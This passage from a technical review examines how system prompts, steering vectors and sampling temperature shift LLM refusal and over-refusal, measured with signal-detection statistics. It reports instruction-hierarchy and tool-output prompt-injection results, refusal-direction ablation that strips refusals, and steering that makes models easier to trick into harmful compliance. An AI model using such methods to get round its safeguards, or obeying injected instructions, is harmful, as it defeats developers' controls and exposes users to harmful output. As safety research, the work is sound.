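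Optimisation instead raised *d'* by 0.35 and left *c* almost unchanged, so the model got better at separating the two kinds of request in this test. The older method of pushing activations along a refusal direction found beforehand reduced both errors further. Both the baseline sentence and the instruction optimised through λ were therefore well below the achievable frontier.

Some of the gain may be luck. Eleven candidates beat the baseline on both errors during selection, and ten did so again in the final test. Only one of those ten, the one in the table, reduced both errors by more than chance variation between repeated replies would explain. It was chosen after the test results were known, as was the older method's best result. The margins of error also don't account for the choice of requests, and the test used only 100 of each kind.

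Optimised suffixes made of real words worked less well. Of the 65 that appeared to reduce both errors during selection, 31 did so in the test. It can be hard to see what their wording has to do with safety. For example, "I will be one of your users" reduced over-refusal in the larger Gemma 3 4B during selection.

The strongest objection comes from other benchmarks. On *XSTest*, with the baseline sentence, the 1B model complied with 1.1% of harmful questions and refused 44.1% of safe ones. All eleven sets of optimised embeddings increased refusals of safe questions, to a median of 52.9%, while median compliance with harmful questions fell to zero, which is again the ordinary trade-off between the two errors. Six of the 76 suffixes made of real tokens reduced both errors, but in no case were both reductions reliable.

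The two studies are compatible. General-purpose safety prompts written by people mostly move the criterion, while an optimiser with access to the model's internals can produce a prompt that improves discrimination on requests like those it trained on. A developer who relies on an optimised prompt needs to test it on requests from other sources.

### When the user disagrees with the system prompt

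A system prompt gives a developer little control if users can override it. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour give developers' instructions precedence over users'. Such a ranking of developers, users and outside text is called an "instruction hierarchy".

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the system prompt over the user's message when the two conflict. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. The paper tested six models from 2024 on 1,200 such conflicts each, built from 100 tasks and six pairs of constraints, with each constraint placed in the system prompt in half of its conflicts. Without a conflict, the models followed a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. In a conflict, they followed only the system prompt's constraint in 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, depending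 on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" helped most models but raised the best result only to 63.8%.

All six models also strongly favoured lowercase over capitals and more than ten sentences over fewer than five, whether the request came from the system prompt or the user. A developer whose system prompt requests lowercase text would see near-perfect compliance and might wrongly credit the prompt. Swapping the two constraints between the system prompt and the user message, as Geng and colleagues did, shows that the models favour lowercase either way.

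Another check is to put both conflicting constraints in the user's message and see which one the model follows. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using eight open-weight models and 41 pairs of constraints. Moving a constraint to the system prompt raised its success rate by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. The move had almost no effect on two other models, so placing a constraint in their system prompt gave it little or no extra authority.

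Newer models do much better on average. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on system rules about forbidden topics, confidential data, tool use and similar matters. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases. GPT 5.4 did so in 98.3% of cases and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. These figures don't directly measure progress since 2024, because many of the rules are explicit prohibitions, which may be easier to uphold than a preference about length.

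Instructions hidden in a tool's output, such as a web page or an email, were harder to resist. The average success rate was 69.6%, and a model could do well against users but not against tools. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tools. Long chains of authority are harder still. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes a benchmark with up to twelve levels of priority, on which the best of 13 models scored 42.7%.

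In McCauley and colleagues' tests, telling models to ignore attempts to override a rule, and reinforcing the rule in similar ways, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked for a violation. Qwen 3 235B's compliance rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. This is real control over an outcome developers care about, but a refusal can count as success when the rule is a prohibition. A developer who adopts stricter wording should therefore also check that the model still helps with requests the rule allows.

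The effects of warnings about tool outputs varied more between models. A detailed warning raised Grok 4.20's resistance to hidden instructions from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5%.

Automated scoring can hide such failures. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' replies and found that, when the user contradicted the system prompt, they tended to prefer the reply that obeyed the user. On examples drawn from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used one of these judges to compare system prompts could end up choosing the prompt that users override most easily.

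## Steering vectors

A developer with access to a model's internals can change its activations directly instead of through text. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each activation at a given layer, that software adds to those activations as the model reads a request or writes a reply. The weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the vector on or off, or change its strength, from one reply to the next.

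### Building and applying a vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts. To build a refusal vector, Joad and colleagues took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones. They recorded the model's activations at one layer and one token position, averaged them within each set and subtracted the benign average from the other. The result is a direction, *r*, which they scaled to length 1. Steering then replaces the activations *x* with

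*x'* = *x* + α*r*

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α away from it. The right size of α depends on how large a model's activations are, so values of α are not comparable across models. The paper used 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B.

Ablation removes the direction instead of adding more of it:

*x'* = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

Here *x* · *r* measures how far the activations already point along *r*. Ablation sets this to zero for every request and has no strength parameter to adjust.

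Suppose *x* · *r* averages 8 for harmful requests and 2 for benign ones. Adding the vector with α = 5 raises the averages to 13 and 7, so the gap is still 6. A steering vector therefore shifts only *c* at the layer where it acts, like a system prompt that pushes every request equally far. Later layers can still widen or narrow the gap, so *d'* may have changed by the time the model answers. Ablation sets *x* · *r* to 0 for every request, which removes any information *r* carried to later layers about the difference between the two kinds of request.

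### Eleven directions with a similar trade-off

Joad and colleagues derived eleven directions from different kinds of non-compliance, and these directions differed substantially. The cosine similarity between pairs was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and for several pairs it was close to 0, where 1 means that two directions point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions built from different prompts of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.95.

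The team tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model should refuse half of each. At α = 100, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones. Ten of the eleven directions had nearly as strong an effect on Llama and Qwen. The eleventh, built from incomplete requests, was weaker on both models but no more selective. For example, it made Llama refuse 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones.

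These rates near 100% can't show that the directions share a trade-off at usable strengths, because any push strong enough to make a model refuse everything will give the same result. The paper's appendix therefore reports Gemma's rates at four strengths. The table gives the range across the eleven directions, and its last row differs slightly from the main results.

| Strength α | Refusal of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
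|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

Joad and colleagues accept that the curves become nearly identical at high steering strength but remain distinguishable at moderate strength, where the gap between the two refusal rates is widest. They still maintain that the trade-off holds over the whole range of strengths.

The table mostly supports them above α = 10. Refusal of harmful prompts is already near its maximum there, so extra strength mainly adds over-refusal. Between α = 10 and α = 30, *d'* fell for all eleven directions, from a range of 2.0–2.5 to a range of 1.1–2.2, although unequal variances could account for part of the fall. The choice of direction also matters more than the main results suggest. At α = 30, the direction built from requests with safety concerns gave 99% refusal of harmful prompts and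 56% over-refusal, while the direction built from requests for professional advice gave 98% and 82%.

Below α = 10, the data can't show whether steering improved Gemma's discrimination between harmful and benign prompts or only increased refusals, because the paper gives no measured refusal rates for Gemma without steering. It takes both starting rates to be 50% by design. If so, a vector built to increase refusals first cut over-refusal from 50% to between 20% and 29%. More likely, unsteered Gemma refuses fewer than half of these benign prompts. The sweep for Llama includes measured starting rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones.

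The directions did control how the model refused. Gemma always justified its refusals by its limits as a machine when steered with the direction from questions that treat the model as a human being. When steered with the direction from incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of its replies. The refusal styles were less distinct on Llama and Qwen. A developer who wants a certain kind of refusal may therefore get some real control by choosing the direction, which would not show up in refusal rates alone.

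Adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse almost everything, but ablating any one of them made it answer at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused. Ablating the best direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds of prompt made it answer 81.1%. Adding a direction only tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, so a developer should also ablate it, to test whether refusal depends on it, before concluding that it is the model's refusal mechanism.

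### FLIPACT and readiness to act

Refusal tests label each request only as harmful or benign. Their criterion also depends on which requests the benchmark includes, so it has no fixed zero and can't be compared across benchmarks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with FLIPACT, a test of whether a model can tell when an action is warranted. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and the model must judge whether using the tool is wise.

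A fixed rule computes the answers. The state of the object is a whole number *v*, with the goal at 0. The tool moves the state by μ steps (1, 2 or 3) in the direction δ (+1 or −1). The evidence for acting is how much closer to the goal the tool brings the object:

Δ*U* = |*v*| − |*v* + δμ|

The correct answer is Yes if Δ*U* is above zero. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room (*v* = −2) to the goal, so Δ*U* is +2. In a dangerously wet room (*v* = +3), Δ*U* for the same humidifier is 3 − 5 = −2. Both questions require the same knowledge of humidifiers, so a model has to use the state of the room to get both right. Language models labelled the properties of the tools, but the rule determined the answers to all 1,880 questions.

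Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's answers with a logistic curve:

P(Yes) = σ(*a*(Δ*U* − τ))

The slope *a* corresponds to sensitivity. The crossing point τ, where the model is equally likely to answer Yes or No, corresponds to the criterion. A positive τ means the model acts less readily than the rule warrants.

The team tested 44 open models. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family. In Qwen3, for example, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Sensitivity also predicted *d'* on three of four existing benchmarks about when to act. Among the 21 models whose criterion the team could estimate well with reasoning switched off, 18 were too reluctant to act.

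The curve only roughly describes how the models behave. Their Yes-rates jumped between Δ*U* = −1 and Δ*U* = 0 and were flat on either side, so the models responded to whether a tool would help or harm but not to how much. In practice τ closely tracks *c* divided by *d'*, so a change in sensitivity can move τ even if *c* stays the same.

#### Steering the decision

The team trained a simple classifier to predict a model's own Yes and No answers from its activations, without using the correct answers, and used the classifier's weights as the vector's direction. They then applied the vector on When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a software tool, using 300 examples where a call was right and 300 where it was wrong.

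| Model | Call rate | Criterion *c* | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.60 | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 → 0.50 | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 → 0.29 | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.37 → 0.55 | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 0.57 → 0.59 | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

All five models became more likely to call the tool, but none became much more accurate. Mistral-24B's criterion ended closer to zero, which should raise accuracy on a balanced test if sensitivity stays the same. However, the published figures imply that its sensitivity (*d'*) fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.9, as correct calls rose from about 57% to 72% and needless calls from about 17% to 38%.

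The team's method allowed such a loss, since for each model they picked the strength with the lowest criterion among those that kept *d'* within 25% of its original value. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can shift the criterion with a limited loss of sensitivity, not that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

On Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-24B, the steering vector produced a shift at least three times as large as random or unrelated vectors of the same length did. The effect was less reliable across a wider set of 16 models. Eleven moved significantly towards acting, but only four also passed all the other checks, which included shifting more than they did under the control vectors and responding steadily to increases in steering strength.

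#### Distillation and training on labels

Dong and colleagues also trained the shift into the models' weights. They steered a model, recorded its answer probabilities on half of the FLIPACT questions, and trained an unsteered copy to reproduce them, a process called distillation. Separately, they trained the same four models on the correct answers. The table gives results on the other half of the questions, in the order original / distilled / trained on correct answers.

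| Model | Sensitivity *a* | Criterion τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | +2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | +1.88 / +0.86 / +0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | +2.17 / +0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | +3.47 / +0.19 / +0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Distillation moved the criterion towards acting in all four models without a significant change in sensitivity, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. A further test ruled out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B but was inconclusive for the other two models.

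Distilling from a copy steered with a random vector of the same length moved τ at most a fifth as far. This was a weak control, because the random vectors disturbed the models' answers 8 to 40 times less than the real ones did. The team therefore steered with eight random vectors enlarged until they disturbed the answers about as much as the real ones. None of the eight reproduced the shift. Four left the criterion roughly where it was, and four made the model give the same answer to every question.

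Training on correct answers raised sensitivity (*d'*) in every model and brought the criterion close to zero. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points, whereas training on shuffled answers lowered it. However, the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks, where *d'* rose in some cases and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers had similar effects.

The distilled shift in criterion carried over to outside benchmarks, moving *c* towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the team could score. For the two Qwen models, balanced accuracy rose by up to about five points on benchmarks where the model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model was already too ready to act, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell by up to four points, but Mistral-24B lost about ten on one benchmark. Before using such a vector, a developer needs to know whether the model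 is too reluctant or too ready to act on the task.

"Readiness to act" also only partly describes what the vector controls. When the team reworded the questions so that "No" meant acting, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the distilled shift changed sign. On FLIPACT, the training had mainly taught the models to prefer the word "Yes".

Some of the shift towards acting went beyond a preference for "Yes". On two benchmarks without a Yes/No answer, the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B moved further towards acting than versions trained only to favour "Yes", but the Yes-favouring version of Qwen3-8B still achieved half to three-quarters of the shift. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score generally worked as well as steering, so a developer may not need a vector.

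### Effects on other behaviour

The experiments so far concern the behaviour that a vector is meant to change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether a vector changes only that behaviour, a property they call specificity. They distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays intact. A vector that reduces over-refusal should not reduce refusal of harmful requests.
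- Robustness specificity means that the related behaviour also stays intact under unusual conditions, such as attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help.

In tests of five steering methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering reduced over-refusal and largely preserved both general abilities and refusal of plainly worded harmful requests. On those measures, the steered models seem to strike a better balance than the originals. But steering also made the models substantially easier to trick into complying with harmful requests, even when the method explicitly aimed to preserve refusals.

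Steering vectors for a different purpose failed in a similar way. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models relied on the document more often and could still answer questions without one, but irrelevant documents misled them more easily. None of the twelve earlier works on steering in the paper's comparison had tested robustness specificity.

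Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more broadly, with five steering methods, three models and 17 datasets on topics from bias to political views. They summarise the side effects as "entanglement", which is the root mean square of the changes on all *n* datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √[(1/*n*) Σ (score with steering − score without)²]

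Squaring makes improvements count as much as deteriorations, so the number measures how much behaviour changed, not how much harm was done. It also doesn't show which behaviours changed. Social behaviours such as flattering the user changed most, with one score falling by as much as 76%, while reasoning scores barely moved. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that steering had almost no side effects.

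The ratio of intended effect to side effects (entanglement) depended heavily on the target. It was as high as 8.7 for steering against bias, but for steering against hallucination (false or unsupported statements) it was below 1 in 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model. The side effects were also hard to predict. Reducing hallucinations that contradict a supplied text made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning.

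#### Overlap with the refusal direction

One type of side effect is easier to predict. A vector *v* built for some other purpose can still point partly along the refusal direction *r*. Adding α*v* then also pushes the model along *r* by

α × (length of *v*) × cos θ,

where cos θ is the cosine similarity between *v* and *r*. If it is negative, the developer is steering the model away from refusal without meaning to.

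Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this idea on six models, using vectors for traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. Under simple attacks, steering raised the rate of harmful compliance by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in one set of tests. Vectors pointing against that direction weakened safety, roughly in proportion to the overlap, and vectors aligned with it strengthened safety. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did not follow this pattern.

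Refusals of benign requests changed in the same way. The self-awareness vector opposed the refusal direction and reduced false refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights was aligned with it and sharply increased them. Part of the apparent loss or gain in safety therefore comes from accidentally making the model refuse fewer or more requests, harmful and benign alike.

The overlap doesn't fully explain the change in harmful compliance, though. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again, the average change shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. A low cosine similarity is therefore a useful first check on a new vector, but it doesn't prove that the vector is safe.

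*Steering Externalities* reports that vectors with practical aims, such as better reasoning, truthfulness or consistently formatted output, also made models more vulnerable to attacks.

### How costs grow with strength

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for using weak steering to limit side effects. Under their assumptions, the desired behaviour increases in proportion to the length of the added vector, while helpfulness falls with the square of that length. They also report experiments that support this pattern.

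If the gain is *g*α and the loss is *h*α², in comparable units, the net benefit is

*g*α − *h*α²

The net benefit is greatest at α = *g*/(2*h*). A cautious developer who steers at half that strength still gets three-quarters of the greatest net benefit, while steering at twice that strength cancels it entirely.

If training has left a model close to its best performance on a task, a small push in any direction barely lowers its performance, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill barely changes one's height. The loss grows faster as the push gets larger, which is the intuition behind its quadratic form.

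The argument is limited because the gain can't keep growing linearly once a refusal rate approaches 100%, which Gemma had nearly reached at α = 10 in the experiment by Joad and colleagues. The theory also covers only one side effect, the loss of ability on basic tasks. An unintended push along the refusal direction is proportional to α, so halving the steering strength only halves the push. Weak steering may therefore preserve a model's general abilities much better than its safety.

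### Steering only some requests

If steering every request with the same strength mainly shifts the criterion, one remedy is to vary the strength by request. The simplest version uses a classifier to determine when to steer. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* fits a classifier that distinguishes the activations of aligned replies from those of misaligned ones. The classifier's weights supply the steering direction, and its decision boundary allows selective steering.

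A gate can improve discrimination because it adds information that the model's own refusals didn't use. For example, a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones has a *d'* of 2.12. A gate could then examine the requests that the model would have answered and force a refusal whenever it detects harm. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests among these and wrongly flags 5% of the benign ones, the whole system refuses 98% of harmful requests and 14.5% of benign ones, and *d'* rises to 3.11.

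Now suppose the gate catches only 30% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, because it tends to miss the same ones. The system then refuses 86% of harmful requests and 14.5% of harmless ones, with a *d'* of 2.14, practically the same as without the gate. The gate therefore has to recognise the harmful requests that the model misses, which good overall accuracy does not guarantee.

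Gating also changes the shape of the traced curve. Raising α with an ordinary refusal vector eventually makes the model refuse everything, but with the gate in this example, over-refusal can't exceed 14.5% however strong the vector is.

Other methods vary the push continuously. DSAS (short for dynamically scaled activation steering) adjusts the strength to the input, intervening strongly only when it detects the unwanted behaviour. AlphaSteer, a null-space method, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activations:

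*x'* = *x* + α*Mx*

It learns a matrix *M* that maps the activations of benign requests approximately to zero and those of harmful requests approximately to the refusal direction. Ideally, benign requests pass through unchanged at any steering strength, which would improve the entire curve, not just one point on it.

How close a method comes to this ideal depends on the examples used to learn *M*, which can only respond to features of harmful requests that are absent from the benign examples. It may fail to steer a harmful request worded like the benign examples, and it may strongly steer an unusual benign request. Even a complete curve measured on familiar requests could therefore look much better than the curve on unfamiliar ones.

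Evidence from related methods gives reason for caution. Goyal and Daumé tested five methods, including partial orthogonalisation, which aims to reduce over-refusal without affecting refusals of harmful requests. It removes from the over-refusal direction whatever that direction shares with the one for genuine refusal. Methods with such safeguards still made models easier to trick, so good results on plainly worded requests didn't mean that the models had improved across the wider range of requests a deployed model faces.

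Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which applies the vector only to certain inputs. It cut one type of hallucination in Gemma-2-2B by 54.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, conditional steering against hallucination made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgements. These results cover one selected configuration for each method and model, not a range of settings.

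### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, keep the push the same for every request but alter the vector so that it damages safety less. They search for a better direction to remove because removing the known refusal direction had achieved little in the earlier study.

An optimiser looks for the direction *u* whose removal from the vector best restores refusals of harmful requests:

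*v'* = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

The altered vector must satisfy two constraints. It must produce nearly the same intended behaviour as the original, and it must not make the model refuse more benign requests than it does without steering. The optimiser raises the penalty on each constraint when the vector violates it and lowers the penalty when the vector satisfies it.

Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance across these vectors and seven test conditions, most of them attacks.

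| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction reversed nearly all the damage on Llama and left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The altered vectors' effect averaged 88% to 113% of the original, depending on the model. The lowest figure was about 75%, for Qwen2.5-14B with a positive strength.

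On Llama, part of the repair came from refusing more often, on safe questions as well as harmful requests. At α = 1, the original vectors had reduced false refusals of XSTest's safe questions by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points relative to the unsteered model, and the altered vectors lost most or all of that reduction. The Qwen results are better evidence of a real improvement because, at the same strength, harmful compliance fell below the unsteered level while false refusals were at most one percentage point above theirs.

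Li and Kasneci measured harmful compliance at six steering strengths between −1.5 and +1.5. With the altered vectors, it never rose more than five points above the unsteered level. They measured the intended effect and false refusals only at −1 and +1. The method therefore improved safety across the tested range, but there is evidence only at those two strengths that it did so without comparably weakening the intended effect or increasing false refusals.

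The result depends on the constraint on false refusals. When Li and Kasneci dropped it for the corrigibility vector on Llama, harmful compliance fell by another 1.4 points, but false refusals rose from 1.8 points below the unsteered level to 13.2 points above it.

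## Sampling temperature

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas temperature acts after the model has finished computing, when the software is about to draw the next token. The model gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At *T* = 1, the software samples from the model's own distribution. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. At *T* = 0, the software picks the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Developers choose low temperatures for consistent replies and high ones for varied text such as stories.

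### A one-token model of refusal

Suppose that refusal depends on a single token, with one logit for refusing and one for answering. If *m* is the refusing logit minus the answering logit, the softmax reduces to

P(refuse) = σ(*m*/*T*)

| Request | *m* | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Benign | −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Raising the temperature makes the model answer the harmful request more often and refuse the benign one more often, and *d'* falls from 3.3 to 1.8 and then to 0.9. Both error probabilities approach 0.5 but never cross it, so no temperature changes which response is more likely.

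In this model, temperature controls the amount of noise. The formula is equivalent to adding random noise to *m*, with a spread proportional to *T*, and refusing whenever the total is above zero. To move the threshold instead, a developer would have to add the same constant to *m* for every request, much as Dong and colleagues added a constant to the score of an answer word.

Raising the temperature helps when the model prefers the wrong response. If a harmful request has *m* = −1, the model refuses it 12% of the time at *T* = 0.5 and 38% of the time at *T* = 2. The effect of temperature on a benchmark score therefore depends on how many requests the model would handle correctly under greedy decoding.

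### Where the one-token model breaks down

Real models can refuse or answer in many different words. Suppose one possible first token begins a refusal and has a logit of 3, while ten others begin answers and have a logit of 0 each. The model refuses 98% of the time at *T* = 0.5, 67% at *T* = 1 and 31% at *T* = 2. At *T* = 2, the refusal token is still the most likely single token, but the model usually answers. If refusals have more uniform wording than answers, a higher temperature can reduce refusals of both harmful and benign requests, as a higher criterion would.

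Refusals often begin with the same words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful prompts from one benchmark under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". They also compared greedy decoding with sampling at *T* = 2 in seven models, on 1,300 harmful and 1,350 benign prompts. The table pools results from their three benchmarks.

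| Model | Harmful prompts refused, greedy → *T* = 2 | Benign prompts answered, greedy → *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.4% → 75.7% | 93.5% → 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.3% → 85.0% | 89.3% → 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.6% → 80.0% | 90.9% → 83.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 83.5% → 82.3% | 83.1% → 83.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.7% → 80.8% | 86.4% → 88.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79.2% → 78.3% | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% → 76.0% | 93.4% → 91.8% |

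Only Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-8B got worse on both kinds of prompt, as the one-token model predicts. The other five refused fewer harmful prompts and answered slightly more of the benign ones. In Gemma-4-E4B, the most affected of the five, *c* rose and *d'* fell by about 0.16 each, so the change was part noise and part shift in threshold. Most of the differences were small for such a high temperature.

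Qwen3.8-27B's decline may partly reflect incoherent text, which the study counts as a failure on both harmful and benign prompts. On one benchmark, up to 7.2% of this model's replies at *T* = 2 were incoherent. A pilot test of Llama-3.1-8B with its default sampling settings flagged 70.5% of replies as incoherent at *T* = 1.5 and nearly all at *T* = 2, so Howard and colleagues switched Llama to a sampling method that excludes unlikely tokens. Many systems similarly sample only from the most probable tokens, which limits the effect of temperature.

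Temperature also changes how a model words its refusals. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the share of replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at *T* = 1 to 47.3% at *T* = 2. The share that were coherent and did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. A developer who counted refusals by their opening words would measure a 25-point drop, nearly all of it due to changes in wording.

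### Better separation with worse answers

Cacioli tested whether temperature acts as a criterion, using factual questions rather than refusals. He preregistered the prediction and ran 168,000 trials, with 8,000 questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

In Cacioli's experiments, raising the temperature moved the criterion, as expected. It also raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in all six combinations of model and question set, although Cacioli had expected the AUC to stay the same. Accuracy fell as the AUC rose. On trivia questions, the base version of Llama-3-8B went from 59.2% correct at *T* = 0.1 to 33.6% at *T* = 2, while its AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

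The AUC could rise with temperature because temperature changes the answer being judged. In a human experiment, a reward for caution can change a person's threshold without changing the stimulus, but here the stimulus is the model's own answer. At a low temperature, almost every answer is the model's most probable one, so mistakes score nearly as high as correct answers. At a high temperature, the model sometimes produces an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Such an answer is usually wrong, and its low score makes it easy to tell apart from a correct one.

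A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Out of 100 questions, suppose the model gets 59 right and 41 wrong, with an AUC of 0.75. A higher temperature then turns 25 of the correct answers into mistakes that score below every remaining correct answer. If the other scores stay the same, the new AUC is

(41 × 0.75 + 25 × 1) / 66 = 0.84,

which is most of the rise that Cacioli measured. The model has learned nothing, and the extra mistakes are merely obvious ones. A developer who used these scores to catch wrong answers would see the error detector improve as the answers got worse.

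The automatic scoring missed many correct answers, so true accuracy was higher than reported. Cacioli argues that this affected all temperatures alike.

### Unstable decisions and stable averages

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied refusals directly by giving 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random sampling) per temperature. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five replies at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

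On average, 7.8% of prompts flipped at *T* = 0 and 19.4% at *T* = 1. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest increase, from 5.1% to 23.6%. Instability was concentrated in certain topics. A separate analysis of Llama used a different judge and combined all temperatures. It found that 89% of copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make replies or measurements perfectly repeatable. Greedy decoding should produce no flips, but small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change which token ranks first. At *T* = 0, Llama gave five identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B for only 17.6%. The judge also gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 prompts on which Qwen's five replies were identical.

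The number of flips also depends on the scoring. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of prompts flipped. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. Using more seeds would increase the number of flips. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing an unusual label on each try, it has a 23% chance of flipping within five tries and a higher chance within ten.

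Earlier work found that temperature had very little effect on average refusal rates. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models complied with 440 unsafe instructions. Three runs at *T* = 0.7 gave similar rates for each of 26 models. Switching to greedy decoding changed the rate by −3 to +5 percentage points in the six models compared.

Individual decisions can be unstable while averages stay stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model always gives the same decision on 352 of the 440 instructions and complies half the time on the other 88. A fifth of the benchmark is then a coin toss, yet the standard deviation of the overall compliance rate is only

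√(88 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 440 ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

This is close to the worst case for such a set, because results on a test item vary most between runs when its chance of success is near 50%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) notes this pattern for coding problems.

A similar cancellation can hide the effect of temperature. In the one-token model, raising the temperature makes a language model comply more often with instructions it tends to refuse and less often with those it tends to follow. The six models that Xie and colleagues compared complied with 18% to 68% of the instructions at *T* = 0.7, so the instructions probably included many of both kinds.

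Average compliance can fall as decisions become less stable. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at *T* = 1. He suggests that high-temperature replies may have been less coherent and failed to engage with the request, in which case the lower rate would not reflect safer behaviour.

### Rare failures over many samples

If a model fails on a request with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent samples is

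1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

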